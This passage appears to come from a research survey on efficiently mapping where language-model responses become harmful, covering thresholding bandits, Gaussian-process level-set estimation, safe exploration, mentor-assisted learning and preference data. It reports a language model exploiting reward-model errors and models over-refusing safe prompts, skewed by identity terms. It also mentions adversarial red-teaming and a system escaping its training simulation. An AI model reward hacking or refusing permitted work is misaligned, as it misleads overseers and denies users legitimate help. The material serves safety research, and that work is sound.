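By this formula, C and D would each get about 1,560 ratings before F got any. In practice, their algorithm estimates the distances and samples the arm with the smallest value of α·n·d² + ½ log n, where α is a fixed constant. The logarithm steers samples towards arms that have had few. They also show that sampling all arms equally can require a budget larger by a factor proportional to the number of arms. With 100 types, of which two are 0.05 from the line and the rest 0.40, equal sampling needs about 28 times the budget of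 the ideal allocation.

Counting mistakes has a drawback for safety because it treats passing a harmful type the same as failing an acceptable one, and passing E the same as passing D. The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for types where a mistake would be dangerous. Locatelli and colleagues note that APT can just as easily use a different threshold for each arm.

### Severity and frequency

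Even a perfect sorting doesn't show how severe the responses below the line are or how often the model produces them.

Locatelli and colleagues describe a method for detecting anomalies that also helps with severity. The learner records only whether each sample exceeds some level. Suppose raters score harm from 0 to 10, and the developer wants to know which types reach 8 more than 1% of the time. This is a new thresholding problem with the line at 0.01. Types near the line need many ratings. If a type reaches 8 in 2% of cases, it takes about 800 ratings to put its observed rate two standard errors above 1%.

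Frequency depends on what people ask once the system is in use, and a developer can only guess at that in advance. Inatsu, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2021), in *Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation*, study the equivalent problem in manufacturing. A maker chooses a design x, and the product then meets conditions w that the maker doesn't control. During development the maker can test any combination of the two. In use, the conditions vary at random according to a distribution that nobody knows exactly. Their method therefore sorts designs by a worst case,

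F(x) = the smallest value, over all plausible distributions p, of Σ p(w) · 1[f(x, w) > h],

where f is performance, h is the required level, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A design passes if F(x) exceeds a chosen probability. In the terms of a language model, x could be a version of the model and w a user's request. If a version handles 96% of last month's requests acceptably, and up to five percentage points of traffic might shift from requests it handles well to ones it handles badly, its worst-case share is 91%. The answer is only as good as the developer's list of plausible distributions.

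### Borrowing information from neighbours

Five types are few enough to rate one by one, but there are too many possible responses or prompts for that. A learner can handle so many only if a verdict on one text also provides information about others.

The simplest case is a single ordered scale. Suppose a developer arranges 1,000 versions of the painkiller answer by the dose they recommend, and the versions are acceptable up to some dose and unacceptable above it. Testing the middle version rules out half of the list, and repeating this on the remaining half finds the boundary in ten reliable verdicts. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor, 2023) starts from this bisection method to plan the path of a sensor that maps wildfire smoke, and traces a two-dimensional boundary through a series of one-dimensional searches. Noisy verdicts make bisection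 slower, but the order still helps. *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (Varude, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that must repeatedly choose an arm by its position relative to a threshold, as in clinical dosing. If the arms are in order, the lowest possible regret depends only on the arms next to the threshold.

Responses seldom form a single scale. *LinearAPT* (Wu, Tsai and Lin, 2024) instead describes each option with d numbers and assumes that the option's mean is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Every sample helps estimate the weights, and so improves the estimate for every option. The exponent in the method's error bound is of order T/(dH), and the number of options affects it only through H. The advantage shrinks as d grows. In simulations with 20 options, the method did well at d = 5, but plain APT began to rival it at d = 20.

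### Level-set estimation with a Gaussian process

A weighted sum is a strong assumption. A Gaussian process makes a weaker one, that similar inputs tend to have similar scores. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, use a Gaussian process to map algae in Lake Zurich, where a boat measures chlorophyll at chosen positions and depths, and each measurement takes time and battery power. They write that estimating a function's level sets from few samples is "a hopeless endeavor" without any assumption about the function.

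The assumption takes the form of a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the scores at two points should agree. A common choice is e^(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the points and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which scores stay alike. Suppose the learner has measured a single point x₁ and obtained y₁, with noise variance σ². If the model starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, then at any other point x it now has

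mean = k(x, x₁) · y₁ / (1 + σ²), variance = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + σ²).

With σ² = 0.1, the variance drops from 1 to 0.09 at the measured point and to 0.67 at a distance of one length scale. At three length scales, it hardly changes. With many measurements, matrices replace the single terms, but the principle is the same.

Let μ(x) and s(x) be the current mean and standard deviation at x. The algorithm of Gotovos and colleagues gives every point a confidence interval from μ(x) − b·s(x) to μ(x) + b·s(x), where b controls how cautious the algorithm is. After each measurement, it keeps only the part of the new interval that overlaps all the earlier ones. It classifies a point as above the threshold h if the whole interval is above h, to within a tolerance ε, and as below if the whole interval is below h, to within the same tolerance. Otherwise, the point stays undecided.

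The next measurement goes to the most ambiguous undecided point. Ambiguity is the distance from h to the nearer end of the interval, which, if the algorithm uses only the latest interval, is

b·s(x) − |μ(x) − h|.

With b = 1.96, this is an older rule of thumb called the straddle heuristic. Suppose the threshold h is 0.5. A point with a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an ambiguity of 0.02. A second point, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15, has an ambiguity of 0.09. A third, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, scores −0.16, which means that its interval lies entirely above the threshold. The learner measures the second point because its ambiguity is highest. That point looks safe and is much farther from the threshold than the first, but its estimate is so uncertain that the true value could well be below the threshold.

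The algorithm stops when no undecided points remain. If the model is correct, every point is then on the right side of h, to within ε, with high probability. For the kernel above in d dimensions, the number of measurements T that guarantees this satisfies

T / (log T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε²

for some constant C. Halving the tolerance thus takes at least four times as many measurements. In the experiments, Gotovos and colleagues used a fixed b of 3, somewhat smaller than the theory requires, so the formal guarantee does not cover the results they report.

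Collecting raters' verdicts one at a time would be slow, but the method also works in batches. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty depends on where the learner has measured, not on the values it obtained. The learner can therefore update its uncertainty after choosing each point and pick the next before any results arrive. With this update, batches of 30 were only slightly less efficient than single measurements. Taking the 30 most ambiguous points without it did much worse, because the points clustered together and gave mostly the same information.

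### Knowing when to stop

A rule that stops the search only when every point is sorted may never stop it. If some point's true score equals the threshold, its interval will keep straddling the threshold however narrow it becomes, just as type F could use up any budget. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) found in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* that this rule often failed to stop the search before the budget ran out.

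They give the undecided group a definition of its own: the points whose scores lie within ε/2 of the threshold. For each point, the model supplies three probabilities, and the learner takes the smallest,

r(x) = min{P(f(x) > h), P(f(x) ≤ h), P(|f(x) − h| > ε/2)}.

It measures the point with the largest r(x) and stops when the sum of r(x) over all points is no more than 1 − δ. The probability that every point is in a correct group is then at least δ.

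The third probability keeps the search from getting stuck on borderline points. For example, suppose a point's estimated score is exactly at the threshold and ε = 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.1, then r(x) is 0.5, and the point is worth measuring. Once the standard deviation falls to 0.01, the score is almost certainly within ε of the threshold, so r(x) is close to zero and the learner moves on to other points.

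Ishibashi and colleagues tested the criterion on standard test functions and on silicon ingots, where the aim was to find regions too contaminated for solar cells. With δ = 0.99, the criterion stopped the search once accuracy had levelled off and, if anything, stopped it late. A rival criterion, which stops the search when an estimated accuracy score reaches 0.95, sometimes did so while the map was still improving.

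Their experiments also weaken the case for sophisticated sampling rules. Gotovos and colleagues found that measuring where uncertainty was greatest, regardless of the threshold, did clearly worse than measuring where it was least clear which side of the threshold a point fell on. In the newer experiments, no sampling rule did significantly better than that simple baseline, possibly because these tests had more noise and re-estimated the kernel after each measurement. A better sampling rule alone may not greatly reduce the number of measurements a developer needs.

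### One algorithm for both aims

*Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) shows that a single algorithm can either search for the best point or map a level set, two tasks that most researchers study separately. The algorithm keeps a set M of unresolved points and is designed to reduce the uncertainty within it.

For optimisation, M contains every point that could still be the best, meaning that the top of its interval is at least as high as the bottom of every other interval. For level-set estimation, M contains every point whose interval still includes the threshold. Almost nothing else in the algorithm changes. In the painkiller example, M would shrink towards A and B in a search for the best response, and towards C and D in a search for the line.

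The algorithm works in stages, each with a target width η for the intervals. It chooses the measurement x that most reduces

Σ over M of max{b²·s(y)², η²}

per unit of cost, where s(y) is the standard deviation at point y. The maximum is the truncation in the name. Once a point's interval is narrower than the target, narrowing it further earns no credit, so the algorithm turns to the points that are still too uncertain. When all the points in M meet the target, the algorithm reduces η and starts the next stage. The chosen measurement doesn't have to be at the most uncertain point. A measurement in the middle of a cluster may do more good because it narrows many intervals at once.

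Dividing by cost matters when measurements differ in cost. On the Lake Zurich data with equal costs, Truncated Variance Reduction did about as well as the algorithm of Gotovos and colleagues. When the cost included distance travelled and depth, it reached a higher accuracy at a much lower total cost. In another test, the learner could choose between three levels of noise, with the most precise measurement costing 7.5 times as much as the noisiest. It began with noisy measurements and gradually moved to precise ones, and it did better than the older algorithm did at any single noise level.

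For feedback on responses, the same approach could combine cheap verdicts from an AI judge with expensive ones from a physician. This works only if the cheap verdicts, though noisy, are right on average. If the AI judge consistently overlooks a missing warning, collecting more of its verdicts will not correct the map.

The size of the search space is a harder problem than the cost. A grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. High-dimensional optimisation methods often search only a few small, promising regions. In *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026) explain why this approach doesn't carry over directly to mapping. A search for the best point can ignore the rest of the space, but mapping requires classifying all of it, and most of it lies outside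 those regions.

Their method places small regions along the suspected boundary, each with its own Gaussian process. A region grows while the scores inside it appear to straddle the threshold and shrinks when they don't. If a region becomes too small, the method discards it and uses a global model to choose a new starting point. In tests on problems with 2 to 1,000 dimensions, the method needed fewer samples than existing ones. The global model still has to classify everything outside the regions, so the method saves effort by assuming that a coarse classification is good enough there.

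### Do these assumptions hold for language?

*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) states that methods based on Gaussian processes presuppose a function that is at least continuous. Chlorophyll levels change gradually across a lake, but the harmfulness of text can change with one character. Adding a zero to the dose in a correct answer about painkillers makes the answer dangerous, and deleting "not" from a warning reverses the advice.

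If the score jumps, the method fails without any visible sign. Raters accept several correct answers, the model narrows the intervals for all similar texts, and the version with the extra zero moves into the acceptable group although nobody has read it. In the algorithm of Gotovos and colleagues, a point never leaves its group once it has been sorted, so the learner will not return to check. Irreversible sorting can reduce accuracy even with physical measurements. In Ishibashi and colleagues' work on silicon ingots, the one method that never reconsidered its decisions settled at a lower accuracy than the others. Allowing points to move back helps only if the learner collects evidence that contradicts the sorting. A developer can guard against this failure by having raters check some randomly chosen texts that are marked as settled on the map.

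All these methods also need a threshold. The developer in the painkiller example chose 0.5, but might reasonably decide later that a medical answer should satisfy 85% of raters. The ratings collected for the old threshold would then be concentrated on the wrong responses. With only 76 ratings of A and 135 of B, there is about a one in seven chance that at least one of the two responses would be placed on the wrong side of the new threshold. Uncertainty about what raters count as harmful can shift the threshold in the same way.

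A threshold is even harder to set if the scores come from comparisons, which show only differences between responses. Gotovos and colleagues partly solve this by defining the line relative to the highest score, for instance as 74% of the maximum in one of their lake experiments. A percentage would be meaningless for a reward model, but a fixed number of points below the maximum would still make sense. The learner then has to find the maximum as well as the line, which raises the theoretical bound on the number of measurements by a factor of up to four. The experiments also needed notably more measurements, and a simple version of the straddle heuristic got stuck on a wrong estimate of the maximum.

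Errors in the verdicts cause a different problem. The guarantees for APT assume independent samples, and when Locatelli and colleagues apply the algorithm to human labels, they also assume that the labellers are right on average. But raters who follow the same guidelines or share gaps in medical knowledge tend to make the same mistakes, and even a slight correlation has a large effect. If any two verdicts on type D have a correlation of 0.01, the 4,857 ratings carry about as much information as 98 independent ones, and the standard error is about 0.05 instead of 0.007. More ratings from the same pool would not bring it much below 0.05, which is exactly D's distance from the line. D would therefore appear acceptable about 16% of the time, while assuming independence would put the chance at less than one in a billion.

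Finally, the kernel needs a distance between texts. Usually, each text is converted into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings are close together. But two prompts about the same subject can be close even when a model answers one safely and the other dangerously. If the length scale is too long, the learner relies on verdicts about texts that aren't really comparable and becomes confident too early. If it is too short, the learner can infer almost nothing about one text from another and has to evaluate each separately, as in the plain thresholding bandit. Bogunovic and colleagues assume a known kernel in their proofs and leave the effect of a wrong one as an open question. A wrong kernel is a practical risk for language models. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied Gaussian processes to them and found that, on three of nine datasets, standard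 embeddings gave worse estimates of the average failure rate than random sampling did.

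## Is a full map needed, or only the part near the best response?

Sorting the painkiller answers uses 97% of the ratings on types C and D. A model that has learned to give type A produces neither, so most of the ratings provide information it may never use. One view is that this is wasteful, because a system that stays with good responses only needs to know the part of the boundary near them. The opposing view is that developers need to know the rest of the boundary too, because they don't control where in the space of responses a system ends up.

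### Searching without crossing the line

The case for a partial map comes from safe exploration, which covers methods for finding the best option when the learner must never sample a harmful one. Physicians face this problem when they choose electrical stimulation settings for a patient with a spinal injury, since a bad setting can cause pain and set back recovery. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues point out in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) that level-set estimation is unsuitable for such problems because it samples on both sides of the threshold.

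Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a "seed", at least one option that the user already knows to be safe, and works outwards. It assumes that the score can't change by more than L per unit of distance. If ℓ(x) is the bottom of the confidence interval at a safe option x, then another option x′ must also be safe if

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between them and h is the threshold. Suppose h is 0.5, L is 0.1 and the interval at x starts at 0.8. Everything within three units of x is then safe. If a measurement at the edge of that region gives an interval starting at 0.6, the region grows by another unit.

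SafeOpt tracks two groups of options inside the certified region. "Expanders" could allow new options to be certified if their scores turned out as high as their intervals allow. "Maximisers" could still be the best option. Each round, the algorithm measures the option with the widest interval in either group, so mapping and the search for the best option share one measurement budget.

With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never samples an option below h, and it eventually names one within ε of the best it could safely reach. Apart from factors that depend on the kernel, the number of measurements this takes is proportional to

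(number of options in the reachable safe region + 1) / ε².

SafeOpt never reaches a better option that lies beyond a band of harmful ones. It also learns little about options outside the certified region, which may be harmful or just not yet proven safe.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. It very rarely suggested a film that the user rated below that threshold. A standard optimiser suggested one much sooner, on its fourth try for one user. A third method always picked the most promising of the options already certified as safe. In simulations it stayed safe but sometimes got stuck, because it skipped mediocre options at the edge of the safe region that would have let it reach better ones. Even finding only the best option therefore requires knowing some of the boundary.

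SafeOpt uses a single score for quality and safety. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, separate the two. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first expands the certified region until no expander has an interval wider than ε, then looks for the most useful option inside that region. This separation would suit feedback on language models, because raters could judge safety one response at a time in the first stage and compare responses for usefulness in the second.

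The team used StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient in 564 trials over ten weeks to find spinal stimulation patterns that improved the patient's grip. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. After about 400, its choices were clearly better than the physicians' best, and it never tried an unsafe pattern.

### Testing only what the optimiser asks about

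Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, object that a learner often does not need the whole safe region. In one of their examples, StageOpt keeps measuring options near the limit even though the data already show that the best option is safe. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) likewise describes SafeOpt's expansion as "undirected".

Their own method, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), is an add-on for any ordinary optimiser. It keeps a pessimistic set, which contains the options that the data already certify, and an optimistic set, which also contains those that might still turn out to be safe. It then works as follows:

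1. The optimiser suggests an option from the optimistic set.
2. If the option is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE lets the optimiser try it.
3. If not, GoOSE measures certified options that could help to show whether the suggestion is safe.
4. It repeats step 3 until the suggestion enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. In the second case, the optimiser has to suggest something else.

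With high probability, GoOSE never samples a harmful option. Its worst-case number of safety measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's, but it reaches that number only if the optimiser keeps selecting options in new areas. In simulated grid worlds, GoOSE found a safe path to a goal with about 40% as many measurements as a method that explores without regard to the goal. On terrain models of Mars, it needed 30% as many.

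*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) uses a similar idea to decide when to stop exploring. Its initial exploration phase ends once the certified region very probably contains the best option, even if much of the boundary is still unknown.

### Two stories for the same class

How much feedback a partial map saves depends on where the best option lies. Suppose a model writes stories for a class of ten-year-olds, and each story is rated from 0 to 10 for how frightening it is. At level 7, 55% of parents find the story acceptable, and at level 8 only 40% do. If the threshold is 50%, the limit lies between levels 7 and 8.

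A teacher asks for the scariest campfire story that is still suitable. Usefulness rises with every level, so the best acceptable story is at level 7. To establish this, a learner must show that level 7 is above the threshold and level 8 is below it. Estimating each level precisely enough to put it two standard errors from the threshold takes about 400 ratings for level 7 and 100 for level 8. A developer who only wanted to map the limit would need the same 500 ratings, so the two aims do not conflict.

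The teacher then asks for a calming bedtime story. Usefulness now peaks at level 2, which nearly every parent accepts. The learner compares level 2 with levels 1 and 3, then stops. It collects no ratings at level 7 or 8, so in this case the search for the best response doesn't overlap with the search for harmful ones.

The overlap in the campfire case is complete only because stories vary on a single scale. If they also vary in how gory they are, the limit becomes a curve across a grid, and the best story is near one point on that curve. A search for that story can skip most of the curve, and the share it can skip grows with more dimensions.

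The best option is also harder to find safely when it lies at the limit. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) calls the distance between the best option and the limit the "safety gap". If the gap is positive and the learner knows its size, cumulative regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds. But the smaller the gap, the longer the learner has to explore before it can start optimising.

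Usefulness and harm often need separate tests. In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025), the learner chooses in each round which option to sample and whether to test its performance or one of its constraints. To identify the best acceptable option, the learner must show that this option meets every constraint. It can rule out each rival by showing that the rival is less useful or breaks a constraint.

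A harmful response that raters also find useless therefore doesn't need to be tested for harm. The harmful responses that matter are those that raters like better than the best acceptable response. In the painkiller example, some raters might prefer a short, confident answer without warnings to type A. A search for the most popular response would find that answer, and only a test for harm would rule it out.

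### Who chooses where the system goes?

In all these methods, the algorithm chooses every sample, so it can keep the system inside the certified region. A language model in public use has no such guarantee, because training can make a bad response rare without making it impossible. If type E fell to one answer in 100,000, a service that answered a million painkiller questions would still give out about ten dangerous doses.

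Users also choose the prompts. The campfire and bedtime requests come from the same teacher and involve the same limit, yet a developer who had studied only bedtime stories would not know where that limit was. A user with bad intent deliberately looks for requests that nobody has studied and needs only one weak spot, so the model's behavior on the average prompt is irrelevant to them.

The boundary and the best response can also move. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that StageOpt assumes an unchanging environment, which in their trial meant assuming that the patient's response to stimulation did not improve. If a hospital moves a medical assistant from its adult wards to its children's ward, the safe dose and the right answer both change, so even a careful map of the area around the old answer covers the wrong area.

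Strong optimisation causes a similar problem during training, even with no hostile user, because it can push the model towards responses unlike any that raters have seen. The usual penalty for straying from the original model only discourages such responses, whereas SafeOpt rules out anything it has not certified as safe. A map of the area around the response that raters like best offers little protection if the response the reward model scores highest lies outside that area.

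In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers failures that would be unacceptable even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler argues that a very intelligent system with any influence on the world could cause irrecoverable harm in a few actions. Developers would then have to train it to be right every time, or very close to it.

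Christiano's approach relies on a judge who can decide whether any record of observations and actions, including an invented one, is catastrophic. With unlimited access to this judge, a developer could search every possible environment for catastrophes before each real use of the system. The developer would add each catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, then start the search again. Christiano notes that this process must end if the system is a competent learner, but that the number of environments is exponentially large.

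A practical version replaces the full search with an adversary, a second model that learns to create situations in which the first one fails. The first model goes into use only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row to make it fail. Christiano hopes that if a good adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either, but he doubts that the method is enough on its own. His doubt seems justified, because if each new kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, a thousand times as much searching finds only about ten more kinds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans instead to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This plan requires a way to measure very low failure rates.

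Replies to Christiano's post raise two objections. The first challenges the assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. Such a policy may not exist if the judge looks only at outcomes, since some environments produce a disaster regardless of what the system does. The judge therefore has to assess the system's decisions as well. The second objection, which supports the partial map, is that a system that accepts human correction would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice, even if it were not very capable and nobody had trained it on them. That may be true, but a developer can't check it by testing only near good responses, because it is a claim about behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

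A partial map is enough if something outside the model keeps its answers within the mapped region. A pharmacy that lets its system choose among 40 approved answers has little reason to study the answers it has excluded. A partial map isn't enough for a general assistant that writes freely for anyone who asks. The space of possible answers is too large to map fully, so the developer has to decide which parts to test. GoOSE tests the options that an optimiser suggests, and Christiano's adversary tests situations that might make the system fail. A general assistant needs both kinds of search, because its developer has to know about the answers it is likely to give and those an attacker is likely to seek.

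### Harmful text and harmful action

Safe exploration is slow partly because the learner can't deliberately sample harmful responses. Developers who study text in a laboratory can, since a harmful response that never reaches a user seldom hurts anyone. Some texts, such as working instructions for a weapon, are dangerous even to keep. For most others, methods that sample on both sides of the boundary between safe and harmful responses suit laboratory work better than SafeOpt.

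This freedom depends on keeping the laboratory separate from the world. *Online Learning 2*, a post on learning to avoid catastrophes, gives conditions under which a system can safely learn from failures in a separate training phase. It warns that the procedure doesn't work if the system can escape its training simulation, because failures during exploration are then real.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, make the separation harder to maintain. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, the information it has accumulated, from the changes it has made to the outside world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the changes. For example, a developer can delete an email the agent drafted, but can't make a recipient forget one it sent.

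In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility. Their draft labels disagreed with the tools' own annotations for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Experiments with files and databases showed that recovery depended on what state had been saved beforehand and what had changed since. They also built a guard that holds back risky actions for approval, and replayed recorded agent runs through it. The guard caught the relevant action in all 29 runs with an identifiable attack, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing caught it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added nine requests for approval.

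With a saved copy, a developer can explore many actions almost as freely as text. The agent tries an action, and the developer observes the result and then restores the copy. Actions that can't be reversed by restoring a copy need a different theory.

### Why one permanent mistake breaks the guarantee

The low-regret learners described earlier keep returning to bad options, which is harmless if each mistake affects only one round. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which this approach fails. A learner has two actions, one that earns a reward of 1 in every round and one that leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever. In a second possible world, the actions are swapped.

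No algorithm can tell the two worlds apart before its first action. If the learner picks the first action with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so over T rounds any learner's expected regret is at least about T/2 in one of the two worlds. With 10,000 rounds, that is about 5,000, compared with about 40 for the low-regret learner in the painkiller example.

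Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the learner returns to the start after each attempt. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed to have low regret under such assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Online Learning 3*, a companion to the post on training phases, adds that standard regret bounds often grow with the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. If the worst outcome is a disaster, such a bound allows so much loss that it is almost useless.

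Kosoy solves this by letting the learner delegate. In any round, it can let an advisor choose, then observe the advisor's action and what follows. In the two-action example, one delegation is enough, because a competent advisor picks the safe action and so reveals which world the learner is in.

In more complicated environments, the learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would ever take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it takes the action; otherwise, it delegates to the advisor and updates its beliefs.

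Kosoy proves that this works if the advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of taking the best action. The advisor does not have to be good at the task, and the learner can end up performing much better than the advisor. For a long planning horizon H (roughly the number of future rounds that matter), the bound on regret grows like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations like H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the learner needs about ten times as many delegations, and its average loss per round falls to about a tenth. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and human supervisors sometimes enter traps.

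*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the finite list of hypotheses and requires the learner's total chance of catastrophe to approach the chance that its supervisor, called a mentor, would have had. This goal is stricter than ordinary low regret, which requires only that the average loss per round approach zero. A learner could meet that weaker requirement while making 100 fatal mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million.

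Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm with access to a mentor either keeps asking for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. An algorithm can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a learner could pick up in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if advice given in one situation remains nearly as good in similar ones. The extra zero in a painkiller dose violates the second condition, unless the learner's measure of similarity treats the two doses as far apart.

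Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to a learner that also has to earn a high reward. It acts alone in situations close to ones where it has already received advice, and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows like

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

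The rate of asking falls towards zero as T grows, but very slowly if n is large. Ignoring constants, the bound allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1, and about 530,000 if n is 10. Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and at that size the bound allows a question at almost every step.

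## What does preference training teach a model about bad responses?

Every comparison includes a losing response, so preference training shows raters many bad responses. How much a reward model can learn from them depends on what each one was compared with. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early example from Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

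### Two datasets that ran in opposite directions

To collect helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the better one. To collect harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful responses, as in the exercise that Ganguli and colleagues describe, and chose the more harmful one. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while harmlessness conversations tended to get worse.

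This design let workers push the models as far as they would go, as red-teaming requires, but it left a gap in the training data. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house, and the model offers two responses, a polite refusal and a vague tip about windows. The worker picks the tip, and the conversation continues from there. The reward model learns that the refusal was better, but the data doesn't include what the assistant would have said next if it had refused and the user had insisted or offered an excuse. Bai and colleagues write that, beyond the opening turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like.

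They also explain that, with such data, a reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores well on any harmful request. To produce it, a model only has to recognise that the request is harmful, which is much easier than learning to be helpful. In an early training run, scores on the red-teaming prompts climbed to the extreme top of the range in the comparison data, while scores on ordinary requests stayed well within their own range. Many of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

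Bai and colleagues eased the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests. They recommended that workers choose the best response in future, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, a skill they compared to hostage negotiation. This is hard to arrange. When they had earlier asked workers to provoke harm but pick the least harmful reply, the workers often got confused and recorded the wrong choice.

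*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI later addressed the same gap in GPT-5. The model is trained to keep its output safe rather than to refuse certain requests, so it can redirect the user or answer in general terms. Models trained this way still produced some unsafe responses, but an automated grader rated fewer of them as moderately or highly severe than it did for models trained to refuse.

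### What the "harmless" winners looked like

Anthropic released the 2022 comparisons, and more than 200 models have since trained on them. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations whose final response had been chosen as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% of these responses were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen because the alternative was worse.

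A ranking could be right in every pair even if most of the winners were responses no developer would want. The Bradley–Terry formula counts a win by a harmful response the same as a win by a good one.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older language models on the data, choosing ones without much previous safety training so that any caution would come from the comparisons. When trained on the full dataset, the models refused between 44% and 63% of unsafe prompts, but also between 16% and 34% of safe ones. When trained on only the helpfulness half, they refused about 0.1% of safe prompts. The refusal figures somewhat overstate the models' caution, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and some of these replies went on to say that the model did not understand the question. The models may have learned to reply this way from the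 data too, since so many of the winning responses had the same fault.

The caution was also uneven. One model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Terms for some groups appear mostly in the harmlessness data, where workers used them to provoke slurs, so a model can learn to treat the terms themselves as signs of a harmful prompt. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms cut that model's overall refusal of safe prompts from 34% to 23%, but had little effect on another of the three models.

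### Collecting comparisons from the latest model

Bai and colleagues also had a problem at the high end of the quality scale. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against one of the two. The reward models gave similar scores early in training, but later the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting that reward model's errors. They attributed this to having too few comparisons between very good responses.

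To address this, they kept collecting comparisons. They trained the best language model they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and language model on the mixture. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. The table shows how the data changed and how accurate the final reward model was on each batch.

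| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Highest-scoring of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Successive trained models | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The reward model's accuracy could fall without the model getting worse, because the two responses in a pair become more alike as responses improve. A perfect reward model would be right 74% of the time on pairs separated by 1.05 points and 67% of the time on pairs separated by 0.71. To check that the new data helped, Bai and colleagues trained one model on 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the initial batch and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

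Repeated collection also moves the data away from bad responses. In the painkiller example, type E, the dangerously high dose, makes up 1% of the initial model's answers, so 10,000 comparisons contain about 200 examples of it. If training cuts its share to 0.1%, the next 10,000 comparisons contain about 20. At 0.001%, they probably contain none. The old comparisons stay in the mixture, so the reward model still rates E as bad, but new comparisons without E add no information about it. The low-regret learners described earlier similarly collect little data on bad arms, although here the shortage results from sampling whatever the current model produces, not from anyone's choice of allocation.

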